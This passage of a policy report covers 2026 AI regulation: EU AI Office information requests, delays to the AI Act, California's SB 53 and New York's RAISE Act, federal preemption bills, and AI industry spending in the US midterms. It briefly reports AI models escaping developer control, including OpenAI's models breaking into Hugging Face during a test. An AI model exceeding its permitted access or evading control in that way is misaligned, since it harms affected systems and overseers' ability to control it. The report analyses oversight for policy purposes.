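The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates the first formal requests to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives August 29, which cannot be right because a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by August 26, when Borak (2026) reported them. That same day, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests had gone out that week, which began on Monday, August 24. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Virkkunen published the following weekend.

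More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests for information. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported Virkkunen as saying that about ten developers of the most advanced models had to explain their safety and security, and about twenty companies had to answer questions on copyright and training data. The safety questions covered protection against model theft, outside evaluators' access, and monitoring after release. The copyright questions went to companies that had published no training summary or had ignored informal approaches. Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reported that Virkkunen later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients.

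The companies replied to the safety questions, and in early November the AI Office was still analysing the answers. On November 6 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, asking how many there had been, which models were involved and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen revealed this in Lisbon, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture, partly because developers don't always know what their agents are doing. The Commission had learnt of some cases from the press.

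These replies brought the EU to the second degree of influence, obtaining information, which the UN panel has not reached. The EU may be moving towards the third, because the Office's questions came with guidance on how to carry out external evaluations, including how much time evaluators need. No developer is known to have changed a test or postponed a release in response. Virkkunen said a formal investigation could still follow. It means little that the EU has issued no fine after four months, since the first large fine under its data protection law, €50 million against Google, came eight months after that law took effect.

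### The amendments that delayed the high-risk rules

While the Commission prepared to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, it also proposed postponing another part of the Act. Its November 2025 amendments, now known as the AI Omnibus, moved the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

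Much of the pressure for delay came from within Europe. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The French and German governments supported a delay for high-risk systems, as did Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness guides much EU policy. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply weren't ready, which strengthened the case for delay. National governments were late too. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which authority would be the contact point for enforcement, although the deadline was August 2025. More than 120 civil society groups opposed the wider package of digital amendments as a retreat from fundamental rights, but they did not stop the delay.

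Parliament adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. With so few votes against, none of the large groups, including those of the populist right, could have opposed it as a bloc. The members who had toughened the Act in 2023 were therefore largely willing to postpone a different part of it. In return, they got provisions in the amended law that oblige the Commission to give the AI Office adequate staff and money, and that put the Office in charge of most AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to the European Parliament's summary.

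The delay left the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models intact, so OpenAI and Google still have to answer its questions about their models. The delay mainly helped companies that use AI for decisions about people, so job applicants and borrowers will wait longer for protection.

One amendment to the AI Act shows that the EU can act faster. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X under another law, the Digital Services Act, over sexualised images made with Musk's chatbot Grok. Legislators then added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, the ban took effect on December 2, 2026, which was about eleven months after the scandal. The harm was easy to understand and almost nobody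 would defend it, which is rarely true in disputes about how to evaluate a model for loss of control.

### American pressure

The United States has tried to weaken EU digital law with trade threats. In February 2025 President Trump threatened to retaliate for fines on American technology companies. At about that time Virkkunen told the *Financial Times* that the EU wanted to "help and support" companies in applying the AI rules, according to a Romanian news report, *Uniunea Europeana incepe investitia masiva in inteligenta artificiala*. In April, American diplomats wrote to the Commission to oppose the code of practice. In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium if the EU changed its digital rules. In December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had promoted those rules, from entering the country.

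In *US pressure has complicated efforts to regulate AI* (2025), Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who helps lead its work on AI, wrote that Parliament was under pressure to fill gaps in the law while the political mood favoured deregulation. His is a first-hand account, but it does not show how far US pressure changed any decision.

The record of American pressure on the EU is mixed. The Commission published the code despite the diplomats' letter, fined X €120 million in December 2025 under the Digital Services Act, and began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on the planned day. The high-risk delay is the most obvious concession, but the Commission proposed it five days before Lutnick made his offer, and European companies wanted it as well. American pressure could still have a less visible effect if officials choose smaller fines or wait longer to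 open investigations, and companies that expect this have less reason to comply.

### When market access gives leverage

A developer can comply with EU rules, leave the European market, or keep selling there and break the rules. It complies if doing so costs less than both what the market is worth to it and the expected penalty for breaking the rules. The costs of compliance include staff, testing, and the revenue lost if a release is delayed.

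Suppose compliance costs a developer $100 million a year and the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. If the fine is the only penalty, breaking the rules is cheaper on average when the yearly chance of being fined is below about 7% (100/1,500). The power to restrict a model changes this calculation, because a company that earns several billion dollars in Europe would risk losing all of that revenue. Both penalties deter less if the AI Office is understaffed, because violations are less likely to be detected.

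EU rules can spread beyond Europe when the European market is too large for companies to give up and making a separate version for it would cost more than adopting the EU standard worldwide. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect." It partly applies to frontier models. Training one costs so much that a developer is unlikely to train another just for Europe, so a European requirement to test a model or secure it against theft also benefits users elsewhere. Features are easier to vary by country. For example, a company can switch off image generation for users in Spain and leave it on in Mexico.

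Companies had delayed AI products in Europe well before August 2026, usually because of data protection or competition law.

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Delay | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Data protection |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Competition rules for large platforms |
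| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months | OpenAI named none |

All four products eventually arrived, consistent with the condition, and some had changed. Google gave users more information and control over their data before Bard's European release, while Meta's assistant initially lacked image generation. Italy got an even quicker result in 2023, when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there at the end of March and restored it four weeks later with an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. Italy thus achieved the third degree of influence on its own by enforcing an EU-wide law.

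Companies have mostly not carried out threats to leave the EU. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

Meta, by contrast, has refused since September 2024 to license its Llama models that can interpret images to people and companies based in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Because Meta gave these models away, withholding them cost it little revenue. European rules therefore have less influence over open-weight models than over paid services, even though the same duties apply to both.

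Developers can also have leverage over Europe when it needs their models more than they need Europe. Anthropic's Mythos is unusually good at finding security flaws, and European authorities wanted to know what it could do to their own infrastructure. Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency access, but in late July the Commission was still negotiating the terms of its own tests, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. That month a parliamentary committee asked to question Anthropic's head of public policy, and the company sent someone else. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, concluded that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe", the IAPP reported. Virkkunen wants Europe to build its own models so that it depends less on American and Chinese ones.

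The EU's power over developers comes from access to its market, so it has the least control over models that nobody sells there. Developers keep their strongest models in-house for months, using them for research and to write code. The Act's safety duties apply during development if a company intends to sell the model in Europe. A developer that kept a model in California only for its own use could largely avoid these duties without losing any planned European sales of that model.

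## American state laws and the attempt to override them

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so American lawmakers can regulate how these companies train models and use them internally, as well as what they sell. The companies can't easily avoid these rules by moving their engineers out of the state, whereas they can avoid some European rules by not releasing a model in Europe. Congress could pass a frontier AI law for the whole country but has not. A few states have passed their own, and since 2025 the White House, some members of Congress and much of the technology industry have tried to take away the states' power to do so.

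### How preemption works

Federal law overrides, or preempts, state law when the two conflict or when Congress reserves a subject for itself. In June 2026, two members of the House of Representatives drafted a bill that would have suspended for three years state laws on how companies build AI models. The suspension would have covered California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress had passed the draft, OpenAI could have stopped publishing the summaries and California could not have fined it. But California could still have punished a landlord who used an AI model to turn away tenants because of their race, since the draft left regulation of AI use to the states.

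Congress can also override only the state laws that are weaker than its own, which makes the federal rule a floor that any state can exceed. A federal rule that stops states from requiring more is a ceiling. Most of the dispute in Washington is now about whether Congress should set a floor or a ceiling.

### What California and New York require

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that the model commits without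 meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control.

The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives large developers five main duties:

- They must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it.
- With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and of the part outside evaluators played.
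- They must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their own internal use of their models, normally every three months.
- They must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.
- They may not punish safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation of the law.

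New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the same model.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers covered | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year | The same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
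| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The penalties are small. OpenAI currently takes in $1 million in revenue about every ten minutes. The EU's maximum fine would be several hundred times as large.

### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

Like the EU's thresholds, this one counts training operations, but it is ten times as high as the one at which EU law presumes systemic risk. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so 100,000 of them would take 29 days to reach 10²⁶. If OpenAI had put all its computing capacity at the end of 2025 into one training run, it would have passed the threshold in about 40 hours.

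Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, while nobody knows a model's abilities until it exists. Lawmakers also use it to spare small companies. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 Senate bill that used the same figure, set high to leave out routine commercial AI. In California a company that passes 10²⁶ but earns less than $500 million a year has to publish only a short report about each model, though it must still report incidents.

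The weakness of a computing threshold is that developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 2027 could be more dangerous than one that needed 10²⁶ in 2025, but SB 53 would not cover the newer model. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after. Only the legislature can make those changes, because it removed a clause that would have let the Attorney General adjust who is covered.

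### How both bills became weaker

That clause was one of many that SB 53 lost. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis from the last days of the debate, lists the changes legislators made to answer opponents' concerns. They dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and let companies withhold their assessments of internal use from the public. Anthropic, unions and AI safety groups supported the bill, while two business associations, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it.

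New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul agreed to sign it only after legislators accepted amendments that removed the ban, cut the penalties by 90% and replaced much of the text with California's. The final law kept New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office. Transformer's *AI's next big blue battleground* attributes the weakening of the California and New York bills to negotiations that industry heavily influenced.

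One change by California's legislators limited several kinds of "critical safety incident" to those that cause actual harm. A model that escapes its developer's control therefore generally counts only if someone is hurt or killed, or if a catastrophe follows. Nobody was injured when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, probably had no duty to tell California about one of the most serious AI incidents so far. The federal draft of June 2026 did not require actual harm, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

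### What developers did in response

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a framework written for the law, separate from its older voluntary safety policy. The law also required the other large developers to publish frameworks. Much of the content was not new, and the law's preamble acknowledges that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily.

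A developer that ignores its own framework now breaks the law, and one that materially changes it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state also receives information about models that developers use only in-house, which EU law mostly does not cover. Obtaining information is the second degree of influence, although the public sees little of what the state receives. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of incidents without company names.

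California has no routine way to check whether developers follow their frameworks. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, predicted that the state would have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The first public accusation came from a nongovernmental watchdog, the Midas Project, which alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied.

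Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires the largest developers to hire outside auditors every year, starting in 2028, to check that they follow their own safety policies. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, which Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* takes as a sign that they expect compliance to be easy. California has since passed laws that set up a register of AI auditors and a framework for independent organisations that assess models. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way of producing evidence for later policy, and credits it with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws. On that view, SB 53's weakness matters less, provided that states can still pass further laws.

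### The override fails in the Senate

Congress nearly took that power away before SB 53 existed. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Senators tried to soften the ban by tying it to federal broadband money, but 17 Republican governors objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect state laws on children and musicians, withdrew from a compromise and proposed removing the ban from the bill. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

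The vote count overstates the opposition to the ban, because Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, its main sponsor, voted to remove it once he knew he had lost. But the ban still failed under the easiest rules it was likely to get, since budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate and the Republicans had 53 seats. House leaders tried to add the ban to the annual defence bill that autumn but gave up in early December.

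### The executive order

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot cancel state laws by decree, so the order told federal agencies to pressure the states instead. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue them, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order was controversial in both parties. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

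David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, promised that the administration would leave child safety laws alone. Two months later, according to Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill*, the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah bill that combined rules like SB 53's with child safety plans. The bill had a Republican sponsor in one of the most Republican states, and AI companies did not seem worried by it. It did not become law.

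In March 2026 the White House published a framework for AI legislation and asked Congress to turn it into law. Its goals included protecting children and restraining electricity prices, but also overriding state laws that placed undue burdens on AI and stopping states from regulating how companies develop it. The White House recommended against creating a new federal AI regulator, so states would have lost their power over AI development without any federal agency taking it over.

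The executive order also gave a task to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. The FTC has proposed a statement based on the order's theory that some state laws make companies deceive their customers. Under this theory, if a state required a developer to change a model's accurate answers because they disadvantage a group of people, the developer would be misleading its users, and the federal ban on deception would override the state law. The FTC can use a statement to warn states and encourage companies to sue, but a court would still have to accept the argument. The theory also has little to do with SB 53, which does not require models to say particular things.

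### The lawsuits over Colorado's act

Colorado was the easiest target. Its 2024 AI Act told companies to take reasonable care that AI systems did not discriminate in decisions about jobs, loans or housing, and Trump's order criticised it by name. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued the state, arguing that the act violated free speech, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. In May, before the act had taken effect, Colorado replaced it with a narrower law that mainly requires companies to tell people when AI contributes to an important decision about them and to give them a way to challenge it.

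The lawsuits probably contributed to this retreat, but they were not the only cause. Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the original act from the time he signed it, local businesses disliked it, and legislators had already postponed it once. The case did not settle whether a state can regulate frontier developers, because Colorado's act covered decisions made with AI, not catastrophic risk.

Other parts of the order met resistance. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the broadband money, and by June the administration's effort had stalled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

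### From a ceiling to a floor

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the June 2026 draft, called the Great American AI Act. Under it, states would lose their power over AI development for three years. In return, the largest developers would have to let licensed auditors inspect them every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance and another industry association backed the draft, while the consumer group Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, objected to its preemption of state law.

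People who wanted strong safety rules disagreed about whether to accept the draft. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that its preemption would do more harm than its safety rules would do good. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht thought the trade worthwhile because it would start building the federal expertise that any later law would need, while waiting for a friendlier Congress would lose time.

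The terms have since become better for the states. When Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act on July 23, it barred only new state duties on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. A Senate draft in September still combined a federal power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). But on November 19 Trahan proposed a version of her bill that would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte has not signed on to that version.

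Transformer had predicted something like this in May. It argued that once Illinois had passed mandatory audits, safety campaigners would no longer accept a federal deal without them, and that each stronger state law would lead campaigners to demand more. The later bills fit that prediction, but the state laws were only part of the cause. The July hacking incidents and the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections also strengthened the states' side.

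### Three bills before Congress

By early December members of Congress had put forward three broad proposals for regulating frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a draft by two House Democrats and one Republican. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

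| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the main duties | Training a frontier model, with duties that depend on what the system can do | Plans to release an advanced model | Plans to release a frontier model or use it internally |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
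| Power to block a model | Emergency orders against an imminent catastrophic risk | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block a release or issue emergency orders |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval required for each model | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The trigger matters because developers use their strongest models in-house long before release. The MONITOR Act's approval rule would not prevent that use, but the SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use as well. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve and how much of the research AI takes over. If a regulator used that power and a developer slowed down because of it, Congress would have reached the fourth degree of influence.

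The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. A narrower proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days from passage to write rules requiring developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes both incidents during structured tests and systems that a company does not offer to others. The Hugging Face breach, which gave the bill its political momentum, began in a test of an unreleased model.

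Developers have been lobbying for versions they can accept. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, as Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reported in November. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would override some state laws. Under it, only the Commerce Department could halt a model, and only after persuading a federal judge. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* notes that in June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The draft would give the government a new legal power while restricting the kind of action it had already taken against Anthropic.

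### One national standard or many

The industry mainly argues that a model is the same product in every state. A developer that had to satisfy 50 sets of definitions, deadlines and auditors would spend money on lawyers instead of engineers or safety. Small companies would suffer most because they have fewer lawyers. The largest states could also end up making policy for people who cannot vote there. The White House adds that China has a single national government and that conflicting state rules would slow American companies down. Some companies also want the single national standard to be light. NetChoice, an industry group, attacked even the June draft's audits as a danger to trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

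State officials reply that Congress keeps proposing to replace their laws with rules it has not written. According to Gizmodo, Public Citizen said the June draft would take away the states' tools and rely on federal testing systems that "do not yet exist". State officials also say they can act sooner when something goes wrong.

The evidence so far favours the states on frontier safety. California, New York and Illinois wrote similar laws, and a developer that complies with the strictest rule on each point can usually satisfy all three. SB 53 also lets California accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, which avoids duplication. The industry has a better case on other uses of AI, such as hiring, where state rules differ much more. Its case on frontier models would also be stronger if several states started licensing them and reached different decisions about the same model.

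A federal floor would not give companies the uniformity they want, since any state could still pass stricter rules. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat behind the Kill Switch Act, accepts that federal rules could replace state ones if Congress set a reasonable standard, but he says he would reject a ceiling. Anthropic says states should keep full authority to legislate unless there is a strong federal law.

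### Sixty votes and a veto

A bill needs a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, because opponents can prolong debate until 60 senators vote to end it. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, the Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will therefore need the votes of at least four Republican senators. They could abolish the 60-vote rule by a simple majority, but the president could still veto the bill.

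Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers. If every member voted and every Democrat supported the SAFE AI Act, it would still need the votes of 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. It currently has one Republican supporter, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who says the bill gives developers clear rules and lets her state add its own safeguards.

Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for new AI regulation, as MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reported in October. He prefers voluntary promises such as September's White House Accord, and his administration has given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. If they meet that deadline, he can argue that a law is unnecessary. Supporters of a law can answer that a president can stop asking companies to keep voluntary promises.

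The most plausible route is a law that Trump would sign. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats align their bills with the White House's March framework, though he doubts they could do so and still satisfy their voters. They could also attach AI rules to a defence or spending bill that Trump wants. Either way, Trump would probably ask for preemption in return, and many Democrats would refuse.

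As of December 4, members of Congress had not agreed on the core of a bill or on how to treat state laws. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January must start again in the next one. Obernolte had hoped for a House vote in December on a package of AI bills. Eleven had cleared a committee by the end of July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

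States are going ahead with their own rules. On November 18 Newsom released proposals to give California its own safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more capable AI without human input, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Such a limit could change what developers build, which SB 53 is not designed to do. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will decide whether any of the proposals become law.

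## Industry money and voters in the 2026 US midterm elections

Whether the federal bills pass depends on who sits in Congress, and the AI industry spent heavily to influence the elections of November 3, 2026. It spent mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Most of the money came from two rival networks, one linked to OpenAI and the other to Anthropic.

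### Two networks and their backers

Leading the Future, a network of political committees, began in August 2025 and wants one federal framework for AI that would override stricter state laws. Its lead super PAC raised $75.1 million, according to Citation Needed's tracker page *Leading the Future*, which is based on federal filings. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who invest heavily in AI companies, gave $50 million of this. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. The network supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. Another committee, Building the Future, began advertising in mid-October for candidates who favour data centres.

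Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to support candidates who want to regulate AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Its nonprofit arm had raised $80 million by September 2026, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network another $1 million. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). But if the group pays for its other work with Anthropic's money, it has more of its other funds left for campaigns.

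The side that favours regulation therefore also gets much of its money from the AI industry. Critics suspect that Anthropic is promoting rules that would help its own business, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. Rules can do this by burdening smaller rivals, though the California and New York laws largely spare them.

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC network, and the two share a strategist. Such a network builds up a large fund, attacks a few candidates who want regulation, and rewards friendly ones in both parties. Other politicians may then avoid the subject even if they are never attacked. The advertisements seldom mention AI, so a victory won with them is weak evidence of what voters think of AI policy. Leading the Future's first advertisement praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "Trump conservative". In the Illinois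 primaries of March 2026, AI and crypto groups promised voters that their candidates would fight Trump, Fortune (2026) reported.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

The network's main target was Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary effectively decides who represents it. Think Big spent $8.2 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) puts spending in his support at nearly $19 million because it counts three AI-focused committees.

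Leading the Future helped to keep Bores out of Congress, but the candidate who beat him, Micah Lasher, also supports AI regulation. Lasher won with 39% of the vote and then promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, who came second, Fortune (2026) reported. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centres.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the attack had backfired. He said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin's explanation leaves out the $19 million that AI groups spent to help Bores, which could also explain Bores' rise. The race offers little evidence that money decides elections, since the side that spent more than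 twice as much lost.

The attack was also meant to warn other politicians, but a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy said the group was unlikely to run such a negative campaign again, according to a news report that Encode AI reposted. Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

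### The South Carolina Senate race

In the general election, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The day after the election, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) put the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million, including her primary runoff. A day later, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gave $4.8 million. The Citation Needed tracker later showed $5.2 million, probably because it included more recent filings.

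Graham received 46.5% of the vote and lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Carson said the result showed that "being pro-data center can't help you" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). But Building the Future spent its money in the last weeks, when Graham's seat already looked vulnerable, so her weakness attracted the spending. Democrats also took the Senate seat in Kansas, where Trump had won by 16 points and AI groups spent only $81,000, which also counts against Carson's reading.

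### What the networks spent and how often they won

Published totals differ because they cover different committees, periods and kinds of spending. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported the largest figure for Leading the Future, while *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) gave a combined total for the AI super PACs.

| Amount | Network | What the figure counts | Source |
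|---|---|---|---|
| Over $140 million | Leading the Future | Money that it and its affiliates announced by April 2026 | Axios |
| $75.1 million | Leading the Future | Donations to its lead super PAC | Citation Needed |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future | Midterm spending, without a breakdown | NDTV Profit |
| $37.3 million | Leading the Future | Spending for or against candidates in 50 federal races | Citation Needed |
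| Over $63 million | Public First | Midterm spending, by its own account | NDTV Profit |
| $20.8 million | Public First | Its super PACs' spending on candidates by July 2026 | Citation Needed |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs | Spending on 68 House and Senate seats up to November 3 | White |

The best-supported figure for Leading the Future's spending on federal candidates is $37.3 million. Separate reports of $27.4 million in the primaries and about $10 million in the general election add up to almost the same amount. The $54 million may include spending on state races, such as more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida.

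Public First's own total of $63 million is harder to reconcile with the others. If AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional candidates and Leading the Future accounted for about $37 million of that, all the other groups together spent about $42 million. At least $21 million of Public First's total must then have gone to something else, such as state races or issue ads.

Elon Musk, one of the AI industry's leaders, put over $445 million into the election. This was more than the AI super PACs put in, though AI policy was only one of his interests.

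Soon after the election, Leading the Future's candidates had won 41 of 48 races (85%), with two still undecided, and Public First's had won 10 of 17 (59%). The comparison favours Leading the Future, which backed many candidates in safe seats. A network that backed 40 certain winners and won only one of eight close races would have the same record. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the two kinds of race for Fairshake, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

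Leading the Future mostly avoided close general elections. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the two AI networks' direct spending had gone to such races. Besides Graham, the network backed two Republicans who lost, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, and spent over $500,000 on each. Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat it had supported in his primary, won re-election in a contested seat.

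Public First also had mixed results in close races. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel. In Alabama it spent $960,000 to help the Republican Rhett Marques win his primary, but he then lost in a district redrawn to favour his party. Most Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost, according to Stan. In those races, a candidate's party seems to have mattered more than which AI company's allies spent money on them.

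Winning candidates don't necessarily do what their backers want. Donalds endorsed state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat whom the network supported with $1.1 million, called for "federal guardrails". Public First is more likely to get what it wants from two winners who have already written AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI Act.

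### What the exit poll measured

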